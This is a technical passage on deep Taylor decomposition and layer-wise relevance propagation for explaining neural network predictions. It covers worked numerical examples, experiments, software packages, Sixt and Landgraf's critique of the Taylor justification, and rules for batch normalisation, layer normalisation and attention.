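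The shares of each neuron's relevance add up to one whether or not $c_j$ is nearly constant, so a network that meets the conditions on inputs and biases always conserves relevance and yields a heatmap with the right total. However, the claim that the heatmap comes from Taylor expansions does depend on the approximation that $c_j$ is nearly constant.

### Four operations per layer

The z⁺-rule takes four operations for each layer. Let $a$ be the vector of activations entering the layer, $R$ the vector of relevances at its output, and $W_+$ the weight matrix with every negative entry set to zero:

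$$z = W_+^\top a, \qquad s = R \oslash z, \qquad c = W_+\, s, \qquad R_{\text{new}} = a \odot c.$$

The symbols $\oslash$ and $\odot$ denote element-wise division and multiplication. The first operation is a forward pass through the layer with only its positive weights and without its bias. The second divides each neuron's relevance by the total it received. The third is a backward pass through the same positive weights, and the fourth multiplies the result by the activations. The vector $c$ contains the factors from the derivation.

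Take a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, all without biases:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 3x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

For the input (1, 2), the hidden activations are 3 and 1, and the score is 2. Since the score is positive, a ReLU at the output would not change it.

| Operation | From $y$ to $(h_1, h_2)$ | From $(h_1, h_2)$ to $(x_1, x_2)$ |
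|---|---|---|
| Forward pass, $z$ | 3 | (3, 3) |
| Division, $s$ | 2/3 | (2/3, 0) |
| Backward pass, $c$ | (2/3, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) |
| Multiplication, $R_{\text{new}}$ | (2, 0) | (2/3, 4/3) |

The inputs receive 2/3 and 4/3, which add up to the score of 2. Gradient × input also adds up to 2, but it assigns the inputs −2 and 4. Both hidden neurons are active around this input, so the score is $x_1 + x_2 - (3x_1 - x_2) = -2x_1 + 2x_2$. Its gradient is (−2, 2), which gives (−2, 4) when multiplied by the inputs.

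The two explanations give the first input opposite signs. This input adds 1 to the score through $h_1$ and subtracts 3 through $h_2$. The z⁺-rule gives $h_2$ no relevance because its weight to the output is negative, so the heatmap omits the subtraction. The z-rule includes the subtraction. It assigns 3 to $h_1$ and −1 to $h_2$, then splits these into (1, 2) and (−3, 2), which sum to (−2, 4), the same result as gradient × input.

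Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 lowers the score to 1.8, as the gradient predicts. But setting $x_1$ to zero leaves the score at 2, because $h_2$ drops to zero and $h_1$ falls to 2. This zero change in the score matches neither 2/3 nor −2. The example also shows how much the approximation relies on large layers. The factor for $h_1$ is 2/3 at the input (1, 2) but 1 at (1, 3), where $h_2$ is zero.

Propagation does bring an advantage over the gradient, because it avoids the jump that gradient × input makes for the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ between the inputs (2, 1.99) and (1.99, 2). The tutorial computes this function with a two-layer ReLU network:

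$$\max\big(0,\ \tfrac12\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac12\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac12\max(0, x_1 + x_2)\big).$$

At (2, 1.99), the third hidden neuron supplies 1.995 of the score and the first supplies 0.005. The z⁺-rule divides these amounts into relevances of 1.005 and 0.995 for the two inputs, and at (1.99, 2) these values swap. Montavon and colleagues saw the same difference in a convolutional network when they moved a handwritten 2 from left to right. The score changed little, but the relevances from sensitivity analysis and gradient × input varied strongly, while those from DTD were reasonably continuous.

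The tutorial advises against building the matrix for a convolutional layer, which applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. A programmer can instead copy the layer, set its negative weights and bias to zero, and call the software library's existing forward and gradient functions. The whole explanation then takes about one forward and one backward pass on top of the original prediction. Samek and colleagues report that implementations on graphics processors can compute hundreds of explanations per second.

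The division runs into 0/0 at an inactive neuron with no positive contributions. Implementations avoid this by adding a small number to the denominator.

### Pooling, pixels and biases

Many image networks contain pooling layers, which combine the activations of neighbouring neurons into one number, often their maximum or their sum. For a general pooling operation, the $L^p$-norm, the original paper writes the relevance of the pooled neuron as

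$$R_k = \Big(\sum_j x_j\Big) \cdot \frac{\|\{x_j\}\|_p}{\|\{x_j\}\|_1} \cdot d_k,$$

where $d_k$ stands for the influence of the upper layers. The fraction in the middle stays the same if the activations in the pool trade places or all grow by the same factor. Montavon and colleagues treat both it and $d_k$ as constants, which leaves a plain sum to expand. The relevance therefore goes to the pool's members in proportion to their activations:

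$$R_j = \frac{x_j}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'}}\, R_k.$$

The original LRP paper instead used winner-take-all, which gives all the relevance of a max-pooling neuron to its most active input. Suppose a pool has activations of 3, 2.9, 0.1 and 0 and a relevance of 3 to pass on. The proportional rule assigns 1.5, 1.45, 0.05 and 0, while winner-take-all assigns everything to the first neuron. If the second activation rises to 3.1, winner-take-all moves the full amount to the second neuron, whereas the proportional shares barely change. Winner-take-all does match what a max-pooling neuron computes, since the neuron outputs only the largest value, and Samek and colleagues list it as an option for such layers. The tutorial suggests avoiding the problem by building networks with sum- or average-pooling.

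In the pixel layer, the bounds of the zᴮ-rule must match the range of values that enter the network. If preprocessing subtracts 0.5 from pixel values between 0 and 1 and divides the result by 0.25, the bounds become −2 and 2. Colour images have three values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and Montavon and colleagues add the relevances of these values to get one heatmap.

The zᴮ-rule takes slightly more computation because its denominator combines three forward passes. One uses the actual pixels and all weights, one uses the lower bounds and positive weights, and one uses the upper bounds and negative weights. The backward step has three matching parts. The w²-rule takes less computation because a program can compute its shares once and reuse them for all heatmaps.

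Positive biases cause a larger problem in a deep network than in a single neuron, because relevance assigned to biases never reaches the pixels and the losses compound across layers. If biases took 5% of the relevance in each of ten layers, only about 60% of the score would appear in the heatmap. The four-step code in the tutorial sets the bias to zero, so the inputs receive all the relevance. For the neuron in the previous section with a bias of 2 and an output of 5, the first and third features would then get 2.5 each instead of 5/3. This restores the total but attributes the bias's contribution to the features.

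The tutorial recommends keeping biases at or below zero during training, which also makes activations sparser and so better separates the relevance of different neurons. It also recommends using few fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from the whole layer below, because relevance tends to spread over too many neurons there. This advice doesn't help someone who has to explain a network that is already trained, and such networks often break these conditions.

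For normalisation layers, which rescale activations, the original experiments skipped the layer in the backward pass, and later work introduced dedicated rules.

### The digit-pair experiments

The digit pairs came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A distractor digit between 4 and 9 appeared beside the digit to be detected. Montavon and colleagues did not train each network as an ordinary classifier. They used a squared error with a target score of 100 if there was a digit to detect and 0 if there was not, so that every positive example would have roughly the same amount of relevance to distribute.

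The one-layer network had 400 hidden neurons. Its biases started at zero and could not become positive during training, which ran for 300,000 steps of 20 images each. The researchers also enlarged the training set by shifting the digits.

The paper checks conservation by plotting the network's score for each image against the sum of its pixel relevances. If a method is conservative, every point lies on the diagonal. The paper checks positivity with histograms of the relevance values on a logarithmic scale, where even a few negative values would be visible. DTD passed both checks, but the theorems already guaranteed that, so the plots mainly confirm that the code was correct.

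The heatmaps are more informative. All the methods placed most of the relevance on the digit to be detected, but sensitivity analysis also placed a considerable amount along the empty image border. The distractor is a rough control because the correct score does not depend on it, but the network may have used it anyway, and nobody tested whether it did.

The two-layer network was the first test of the relevance models. Its first layer had 400 ReLU neurons and summed their outputs in groups of four to give 100 values. These values fed a second layer of 400 neurons, and the sum of that layer's outputs was the score. The researchers applied the z⁺-rule at the top and trained a min-max model to predict the relevances that the rule assigned to the 100 values. They compared this model with the training-free one, using the zᴮ-rule to pass relevance to the pixels in both cases.

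The min-max heatmaps were nearly conservative, the training-free heatmaps were fully conservative, and neither contained negative relevance. The two sets looked similar in quality, and both resembled the heatmaps for the one-layer network. Training a relevance model brought no visible benefit, and Montavon and colleagues used only the training-free version on larger networks. Sensitivity analysis and the nearest-root expansion produced noisy, incomplete heatmaps on the deeper network.

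The comparison of DTD with earlier LRP rules in the paper's supplement gave mixed results. DTD's heatmaps looked similar across networks and data sets, while the best LRP parameters differed from case to case. For example, α = 2, β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogleNet and a lot of negative relevance on the digits. Some LRP settings also left relevance on the distractor. But LRP's heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of an image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged this advantage and left its cause to future work.

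### Photographs and large networks

CaffeNet and GoogleNet came from the ImageNet challenges of 2012 and 2014, in which networks sort photographs into a thousand classes. Montavon and colleagues left both networks unchanged. They used the zᴮ-rule in the first convolutional layer and the z⁺-rule in all higher layers, and assigned a share of the relevance to positive biases. The test photographs came from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons.

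The paper shows eight examples, labelled frog, shark, cat, sheep, matchstick, motorcycle, scooter and stupa (a domed Buddhist monument). Relevance concentrated on the shark's dorsal fin, the cat's head, the flame above the matches and the motorcycle's wheels. In the pictures with two frogs and two stupas, both objects received relevance. The wood behind the matches and the grass behind the motorcycle received little. The method did less well on sheep that overlapped against a background of the same colour and on a scooter in a busy street, where a significant amount of relevance went to the background.

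The heatmaps for a ninth photograph, of a volcano, outlined the mountain, with relevance on both sides of the edge. Enlarging them revealed a grid pattern caused by the stride, the number of pixels a convolutional layer moves its weights at each step. CaffeNet's first layer has a stride of 4 and GoogleNet's has a stride of 2, so the grids had different spacings. The tutorial later suggested shifting the image by a few pixels in several directions, explaining each version, shifting the heatmaps back and averaging them.

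All of this evidence is visual. A heatmap that covers the whole frog would look plausible even if the network had recognised the frog from its eyes alone. The paper did not measure how the scores changed when the highlighted regions were removed, and it referred readers to a separate study for a broader comparison of methods.

Montavon and colleagues also noted that the two networks produced very similar heatmaps, and took this as a sign that the method works regardless of architecture. The networks may have relied on the same features, but similar heatmaps would also result if the method responded mainly to edges in the photograph and only weakly to what each network had learned. They judged GoogleNet's heatmaps to be better because more relevance fell on the truly relevant parts of the image, and linked this to the network's higher accuracy. No one could verify that judgment from the heatmaps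 without knowing which parts of the image each network used.

### Current software

The most direct way to run these rules in 2026 is with Zennit, a package for the PyTorch library. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. PyTorch computes gradients in a backward pass, and Zennit attaches to each layer a function that replaces the gradient with relevance. PyTorch then returns the heatmap as the "gradient" of the input.

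Zennit's documentation lists the rules as ZPlus, ZBox and WSquare and cites the deep Taylor paper for all three. ZPlus differs from the original rule when inputs are negative, because it selects positive products of input and weight rather than positive weights. For the input (2, −2, 1) in the previous section, where each feature adds 2 to the sum, ZPlus gives all three features the same relevance, while the original rule gives the second feature none. Zennit also keeps biases unless the user sets them to zero, so the heatmap may add up to less than the score.

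In Zennit, users assign rules to layers with a composite. Two of the ready-made composites on its package page, EpsilonPlus and EpsilonGammaBox, use the ε-rule in fully connected layers. This rule is the z-rule with a small extra term in the denominator, so neither composite reproduces the original DTD. To reproduce it, the user has to assign ZBox to the first layer and ZPlus to all the others. Pooling also needs attention, because a max-pooling layer without its own rule uses the ordinary gradient, which goes entirely to the largest activation (winner-take-all).

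For networks built with Keras and TensorFlow, iNNvestigate offers the method under the name "deep_taylor". Its example removes the softmax from VGG16, an image classifier, before explaining a prediction. Using iNNvestigate is more convenient than assembling the rules by hand, but Anders and colleagues, who develop Zennit, consider it hard to extend with new rules. They also found that Captum, a PyTorch package, supported only one LRP rule, the ε-rule, and could not assign different rules to different layers.

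Among smaller projects, Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview* documents the z⁺-rule for Julia with the bias in the denominator, and *autoLRP*, a new PyTorch package by Alasad (2026), has "zplus" and "zbox" options. LXT's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Transformers* covers language models and other transformers, whose attention layers need additional rules.

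## Whether the Taylor expansion justifies the rules

The z⁺-rule conserves relevance whether or not its derivation is correct. The derivation still matters because people have cited it as a reason to trust the heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf quote a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues that lists among LRP's main advantages "its theoretical underpinning making it a trustworthy and robust explanation method". But in *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) had found that heatmaps from DTD and several related methods did not depend on the parameters of a network's later layers. An expansion of the network's function should depend on those parameters, so Sixt and Landgraf looked for the fault in the theory.

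They analysed the recursion in its exact form, without the relevance models that make it practical. Let $R_j(x)$ be the relevance of neuron $j$ as a function of the activations $x$ in the layer below. DTD chooses a root $\tilde x^{(j)}$ for each neuron and gives the layer below the relevances

$$R(x) = \sum_j \nabla R_j\big(\tilde x^{(j)}\big) \odot \big(x - \tilde x^{(j)}\big).$$

The root may depend on $x$. The result is again a function of the activations, and the next step expands it one layer down.

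### Roots and linear regions

The first-order expansion is guaranteed to be exact only in the input's linear region, and Sixt and Landgraf prove by induction, from the output downwards, that the recursion does not enlarge that region. The set on which all the relevances in a layer are linear is never larger than the linear region of the network above that layer. For a conservative method, this follows because the relevances add up to the score, and a sum of linear functions is linear.

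Keeping the biases at or below zero does not help. It gives a single neuron a usable root on the way to the origin, but with several neurons, the search may enter another linear region before the total output reaches zero. Take a network with one input and the score

$$f(x) = \max(0,\ x - 1) + \max(0,\ x - 2).$$

At $x = 3$ the score is 2 + 1 = 3 and the slope is 2. As $x$ falls, the second neuron switches off at 2 and the first at 1. Just above 1 the score is almost zero, but the slope is 1, so an expansion at that point assigns 1 · (3 − 1) = 2 to the input and leaves a third of the score unassigned.

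Giving each neuron its own root solves the problem in this network. The first neuron's root is 1 and the second's is 2, and their expansions are exact, giving 2 and 1. The network's linear region at $x = 3$ ends at 2, so the first root lies outside it. Restricting roots to that region is therefore stricter than necessary when neurons have separate roots. A neuron's relevance only has to be linear between its own root and the input. For a network with one hidden layer, Sixt and Landgraf accept any root in the neuron's active set.

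Deeper networks can lose this freedom, because the relevance of one neuron depends on the others. The earlier two-layer example had hidden neurons $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, 3x_1 - x_2)$ and output $y = h_1 - h_2$. Under the z⁺-rule, the relevance of $h_1$ is $h_1 - h_2$, which is the output of the whole network. An exact expansion of $h_1$'s relevance therefore involves the same regions as an expansion of the whole network.

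### Fixed roots lead back to the gradient

Suppose that the roots stay where they are when the input changes slightly. The derivative of each relevance then contains only the network's own derivatives, and the chain rule multiplies them together, layer by layer, into the gradient of the score. If the neurons in a layer also share a root, the heatmap is

$$R(x) = \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x),$$

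plus any relevance left at the root. With the origin as the root, this is gradient × input. Sixt and Landgraf present the result as a generalisation of an earlier finding by Shrikumar and colleagues, who had shown it for the z-rule.

In the two-layer example, the gradient at (1, 2) is (−2, 2), and the score is zero wherever the two inputs are equal. The root (0, 0) gives the relevances (−2, 4), the root (1, 1) gives (0, 2), and the root (2, 2) gives (2, 0). All three roots are on the edge of the linear region that contains the input, so the expansions are exact. Even when the method reduces to the gradient, the relevance of each input depends on which root the user chooses.

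Sixt and Landgraf consider using a fixed root for each linear region legitimate and even attractive, since the user would have to search for a root only once per region. But such an explanation can change abruptly when the input crosses into a new region, and Montavon and colleagues had wanted something more stable than the gradient.

### Moving roots can justify any heatmap

The DTD rules use roots that move with the input, so the derivative of a relevance has a second part that comes from the root's movement. Sixt and Landgraf show that this part enters the relevances one layer down, and that the theory restricts it only by requiring the root to stay in the right region.

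The two-layer example is small enough to show how much this matters. Any point at which the two hidden activations are equal is a root of the output $h_1 - h_2$. Call the root $(s, s)$ and let it move according to

$$s = \alpha h_1 + (1 - 3\alpha)\, h_2,$$

where $\alpha$ is any number. At the input (1, 2), the hidden activations are 3 and 1, so $s = 3\alpha + 1 - 3\alpha = 1$. The root is (1, 1) for every $\alpha$, and the hidden neurons always receive the relevances 2 and 0. But $\alpha$ changes how the relevance of $h_1$ depends on the inputs:

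$$R_{h_1} = h_1 - s = (8\alpha - 2)\,x_1 + (2 - 4\alpha)\,x_2.$$

Expanding this function at the origin gives the two inputs $8\alpha - 2$ and $4 - 8\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Position of the root, $s$ | Relevance of $h_1$ | Relevances of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $h_2$ | $-2x_1 + 2x_2$ | (−2, 4) |
| 1/4 | $(h_1 + h_2)/4$ | $x_2$ | (0, 2) |
| 1/3 | $h_1/3$ | $\tfrac23(x_1 + x_2)$ | (2/3, 4/3) |
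| 1/2 | $(h_1 - h_2)/2$ | $2x_1$ | (2, 0) |
| 7/8 | $(7h_1 - 13h_2)/8$ | $5x_1 - \tfrac32 x_2$ | (5, −3) |

Every row uses the same root points at the output and at the inputs, and the relevances in each row add up to 2. The first row uses the z⁺-rule's own root, since the rule lowers $h_1$ until it equals $h_2$ and leaves $h_2$ unchanged. Following that choice exactly gives gradient × input. The heatmap that the z⁺-rule actually produces is in the third row, which uses a different root function. Requiring positive relevances restricts $\alpha$ to between 1/4 and 1/2, but this range still permits every positive division of the score between the two inputs.

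The table assumes that $h_2$, whose relevance is zero at this input, passes on no relevance. Its root can be a point right next to the input on the line to the origin, where the relevance of $h_2$ is also zero. If $h_2$ also used the origin as its root, its contributions would turn every row back into (−2, 4). The freedom therefore comes from combining moving roots with separate roots for different neurons, and the practical rules use both. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory that can justify anything is insufficient.

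### Smooth activations

A ReLU network has linear regions because the ReLU has a kink. Replacing the ReLU with the softplus function, $\ln(1 + e^z)$, which is a smooth approximation of it, removes the region boundaries that a root must not cross. But the first-order expansion is then no longer exact, and an acceptable approximation might need an unreasonable number of higher-order terms.

The recursion adds another difficulty because each relevance already contains a first derivative of the layer above, evaluated at a root that moves with the input. Differentiating this relevance in the next step produces a second derivative, and a network with $n$ layers leads to derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf say it is unclear how such chains of derivatives behave. In their analysis of ReLU networks, the higher-order terms vanish, but they note in their proof that these terms remain in transformers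 and in LSTMs, a type of recurrent network.

### Where the roots fall in practice

The practical version of DTD does not carry out the exact recursion. It calculates the upper relevances only at the actual input, not at the roots. It also finds each root along a fixed direction, without ensuring that the root stays in the right linear region. Sixt and Landgraf tested where the roots fall in a network with ten inputs and three ReLU layers of ten neurons each. The weights were random and the biases were zero or negative. They left the network untrained because one network with inconsistent results is enough to refute a general claim.

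Sixt and Landgraf drew 1,000 random inputs for which the network's output was above 0.1 and explicitly calculated the roots for the z-, w²- and z⁺-rules and for the γ-rule with γ = 1. The γ-rule shrinks all features towards zero, and with γ = 1 it shrinks those with positive weights twice as fast as the others. It equals the z-rule at γ = 0 and approaches the z⁺-rule as γ grows. They compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

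None of the four rules placed all its roots in the right region. Under the γ-rule, the gradient at the root matched the gradient at the input for only 38.70% of the roots. This is an upper limit on the share in the right region, because two separate regions can have the same gradient. In 13.85% of cases, the network's output was the same at the root as at the input. Such a root may switch off a hidden neuron, but it doesn't remove anything the network's output depends on.

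The exact percentages deserve less weight than the general finding. If the network's gradient differs between the input and the root, some neuron has switched on or off between them, but the expansion of a particular neuron's relevance can still be exact, as in the one-input network above. The paper's pseudocode also moves each root by a distance proportional to the neuron's relevance, whereas the derivation moves it to the plane where the neuron's activation reaches zero. For $h_1$ in the two-layer example, with an activation of 3 and a relevance of 2, the derivation puts the root at (0, 0) and the pseudocode puts it at (1/3, 2/3), where $h_1$ is still 1. Both versions yield the same heatmap, so the difference would not show up in Sixt and Landgraf's comparison with Captum's implementation, which found close agreement. The network was also small and untrained, so the percentages are a poor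 guide to how often the problem occurs in a trained image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse because they have more regions.

### Is the factor nearly constant?

A root in the right place is still not enough, because the training-free model also treats the factor $c_j$ as a constant. In the two-layer example the factor for $h_1$ is

$$c = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{h_1} = 1 - \frac{h_2}{h_1}.$$

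At (1, 2) it equals 2/3. If $h_1$ falls from 3 to 2 while $h_2$ stays at 1, the factor falls to 1/2. With the factor frozen at 2/3, the model replaces the true relevance, $-2x_1 + 2x_2$, by $\tfrac23(x_1 + x_2)$. Both functions equal 2 at the input, but their gradients differ. The product rule shows what the model leaves out:

$$\underbrace{(-2,\ 2)}_{\text{true gradient}} = \underbrace{\big(\tfrac23,\ \tfrac23\big)}_{\text{kept}} + \underbrace{\big(-\tfrac83,\ \tfrac43\big)}_{\text{dropped}}.$$

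The dropped term is larger than the one the model keeps, and it reverses the sign of the first input's derivative.

The root does not cause the error here. Both functions are zero at the origin, and they agree all along the line from there to the input, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ shrink in proportion and their ratio stays the same. But agreement along one line fixes only the total relevance. How that total divides between the inputs depends on how the function changes away from the line. Both (2/3, 4/3) and (−2, 4) add up to 2, so a conservation check cannot detect the error.

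Montavon and colleagues argue that sums over many neurons dilute the effect of one activation on $c_j$, which is correct when only that activation changes. Replace $h_1$ by 400 identical neurons and $h_2$ by another 400, with output weights of 1/400 and −1/400. Lowering one copy of $h_1$ from 3 to 2 now changes its factor by only about 0.04%. However, the Taylor expansion needs the derivative with respect to an input, and a change in $x_1$ changes all 800 neurons at once. Each copy of $h_1$ has the relevance $(h_1 - h_2)/400$, so its true gradient and the model's gradient are each 1/400 of what they were before, and the relative difference between them is unchanged. A wider layer therefore does not necessarily dilute the effect of an input that many neurons share. In a trained network some of these joint effects may cancel, but a large number of neurons does not guarantee it.

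Sixt and Landgraf make a different objection, that no factor can be constant over all inputs because another input can produce a totally different output. They allow that the factor could be roughly constant if the root stays in the input's linear region. But in the two-layer example, the factor varies considerably even within a region. It is 2/3 at the input (1, 2) and 0.4 at (1, 1.5), which is in the same region.

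The tutorial's formula for the factor also shows when the approximation is good:

$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+\ \frac{\max\big(0,\ \sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k} + b_k\big)}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\ c_k.$$

The fraction compares the output of neuron $k$ with its positive contributions alone. If the layers above neuron $j$ have no negative weights and no biases, the fraction is 1 for every active neuron, and $c_j$ is exactly constant as long as the same neurons stay active. Negative weights and biases make $c_j$ vary. In the two-layer example, the negative weight from $h_2$ to the output causes the entire error.

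The tutorial's network for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ meets this condition because its three output weights are all 1/2. At the input (2, 1.99), the z⁺-rule's root is (1.99, 1.99) for the first hidden neuron and the origin for the third, and both expansions are exact. The second neuron is inactive. The resulting relevances, 1.005 and 0.995, come from an actual sequence of Taylor expansions, and they avoid the jump in gradient × input because each neuron has its own root. The network with 400 ReLU neurons and a summed output, which Montavon and colleagues used for the digit pairs, also meets the condition. Deep networks such as CaffeNet and GoogleNet do not, because they have negative weights in their upper layers, and the derivation does not show how large the error is in those networks.

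### What the expansion is still good for

Montavon and colleagues said their derivation was meant to reconcile two ways of explaining a network, one that treats it as a mathematical function and one that passes messages between neurons by fixed rules. They gave the example of error backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, which can be interpreted both ways. They never offered the derivation as a proof that relevance ends up on the right pixels. Samek and colleagues add that researchers still haven't agreed on a mathematical definition of an explanation or on the axioms it should satisfy.

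Sixt and Landgraf respond by pointing to Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide a payoff among players. Four axioms determine these values uniquely. DTD has no comparable set of axioms and leaves the user to choose a root at every neuron. A uniqueness theorem would give users who accepted its axioms a single answer, though it would not show that the axioms suit their question.

The exact expansion is not necessarily the better explanation. Samek and colleagues object that gradient × input uses a root close to the origin, which is usually far from the input. The root is therefore not very informative about that particular prediction, and in their view it causes spurious negative relevance. They also regard gradients in deep networks as noisy. Following Sixt and Landgraf's conditions strictly, with fixed and shared roots, produces exactly this kind of explanation. Departing from the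 exact expansion may well improve a heatmap, but the improvement needs separate evidence because the Taylor theorem no longer provides it.

The Taylor expansion holds up better as a way of designing and comparing rules than as a justification for them. It led to the zᴮ-rule for pixels with bounded values. It also places sensitivity analysis, gradient × input and the DTD rules in one framework, where the expansion point is the reference the input is compared with. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2016) kept this framework but proposed choosing the direction from a model of the data instead of the input domain.

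Other changes to the rules were made for reasons unrelated to Taylor expansions. Nyiri and Gibaru (2025) redefined LRP because they saw division by small values as the main drawback of existing versions. In a 2019 overview that Sixt and Landgraf discuss, Montavon and colleagues moved from using the z⁺-rule in all hidden layers to mixing the z-, ε- and γ-rules. They advised users to inspect the network's layers and "to ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him". Following this advice is a reasonable way to make heatmaps readable, but it favours explanations that look plausible and cannot replace the missing justification.

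Measuring the results is a stronger basis for choosing a rule than its Taylor derivation. The 2017 tutorial by Montavon and colleagues recommended using a feature-removal test to choose between rules when the default ones gave unsatisfactory heatmaps. The z⁺-rule, which has the Taylor derivation, does not always perform best when the results are measured. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) compared rules on graph neural networks, which process data as nodes and connections. It used synthetic data with planted signals, so the correct nodes were known. When the signal had a clear structure, the ε- and γ-rules always ranked a correct node first, while the αβ- and z⁺-rules did so in about 60 to 64% of cases. The ε- and γ-rules also put 93 to 98% of the relevance on the correct nodes, against roughly 55 to 67% for the other two.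 All four had trouble with sparse signals, on which the network itself was less accurate. The z⁺-rule might do better on photographs, but its derivation gives no reason to expect this.

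## Rules for normalisation, gates and attention

The rules so far are for neurons that apply a ReLU to a weighted sum. Most current networks also contain layers that divide activations by how widely they vary, or that multiply one activation by another. In such layers, the relevances given by gradient × input may not add up to the output. Their sum measures how fast the output would change if all the inputs grew in proportion. In a weighted sum without a bias, increasing every input by 1% increases the output by 1%, so the relevances add up to the output. In a product of two inputs, the same increase raises the output by about 2%, so the relevances add up to twice the output. If a layer rescales its inputs to a standard size, the increase leaves its output unchanged, so the relevances add up to zero.

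### Merging batch normalisation into the linear layer

Batch normalisation takes a neuron's weighted sum $z = \sum_i x_i w_i + b$, subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $g$ and shift $d$:

$$y = g\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + d.$$

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the current batch of examples. Once the network is in use they are constants, so the operation is linear, and a programmer can merge it into the layer before it:

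$$w_i' = \frac{g\, w_i}{\sigma}, \qquad b' = \frac{g\,(b - \mu)}{\sigma} + d.$$

The merged network computes the same outputs as the original, but its heatmaps can be very different. Suppose $z = x_1 - 2x_2$, with $g = -1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\mu = d = 0$. On the input (1, 2), $z$ is −3 and $y$ is 3. If a program passes relevance through the normalisation unchanged and then applies the z⁺-rule to the weights 1 and −2, the first input receives all 3. The merged layer has the weights −1 and 2, so the second input receives all 3. The merged version is the sensible one because the first input lowers the output.

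Researchers call this rewriting canonisation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits it to Guillemot and colleagues and to Yeom and colleagues. LRP can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function, which violates implementation invariance. Canonisation addresses this violation, so a user should merge these layers before applying any LRP rule.

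### One product, two repairs

An attention layer multiplies values by attention weights. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4 to give 2. The derivative with respect to the weight is 4, so gradient × input assigns the weight a relevance of 4 × 0.5 = 2. The derivative with respect to the value is 0.5, so the value also gets 0.5 × 4 = 2. The total relevance is 4, but the output is 2.

One repair treats the weight as a constant and assigns all 2 units of relevance to the value. The explanation then accounts for the information that arrived, but not for why the network let half of it through. An input that affected only the weight receives no relevance from this product, even if changing that input would have blocked the value completely.

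The other repair gives 1 to each factor. It treats both as equally necessary, which makes sense because setting either to zero makes the output zero. However, it ignores their sizes, so a weight of 0.01 and a value of 200 would also receive 1 each.

This problem arose in recurrent networks before it did in transformers. An LSTM reads a sequence step by step and multiplies its signals by gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the data. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) reports that Arras and colleagues had already justified treating LSTM gates as constants, and that the resulting explanations outperformed gradient-based ones. As with attention, the drawback is that the word "not" would receive no relevance if it influenced a prediction only by closing a gate.

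### Where conservation fails in a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention head computes a new embedding $y_j$ for each position $j$ as a weighted average of the token embeddings $x_i$:

$$y_j = \sum_i x_i\, p_{ij}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \exp(q_{i'j})}.$$

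The score $q_{ij}$ measures how well a "key" computed from token $i$ matches a "query" computed from token $j$. The second formula is the softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Each token therefore affects the output through both its content and the weights.

In an early attempt to use LRP here, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) ranked attention heads by relevance and stopped the backward pass at the layer of interest, without continuing to the tokens. Ali and colleagues wanted relevance for the tokens, so they rewrote gradient × input as a backward rule and checked each component for conservation. For an attention head they obtained

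$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},\, x)^\top \frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}.$$

Here $x'_j$ are the tokens that supply the queries, and $\mathrm{Cov}_j$ is the covariance between scores and token embeddings, with the attention weights as probabilities. The last term is the error, which is unlikely to vanish because the network computes the scores from the same tokens.

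Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional embeddings of 1.10 and 0, the query is 1, and each score is the embedding times the query. The attention weights are then 3/4 and 1/4, and the output is 0.82. Gradient × input assigns 1.05 to the first token and 0.23 to the query, so the total is 55% more than the output.

Layer normalisation causes a larger error. Transformers use it instead of batch normalisation, and it computes the mean and variance afresh for each input:

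$$y_i = \frac{x_i - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}}, \qquad \sum_i R(x_i) = \Big(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\Big) \sum_i R(y_i).$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, only about a millionth of the relevance passes through. Canonisation can't help, because the divisor depends on the input, which makes the layer nonlinear.

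### Freezing the weights and the divisor

Ali and colleagues treat both the attention weights and the divisor as constants while computing the explanation. Each component then becomes a linear layer, to which they apply the z-rule. For attention heads and layer normalisation, respectively, this gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, p_{i'j}}\, R(y_j), \qquad R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - \frac1N)}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,(\delta_{i'j} - \frac1N)}\, R(y_j).$$

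The symbol $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of activations averaged. In the two-token example, the first token now receives the full 0.82 and the query receives nothing.

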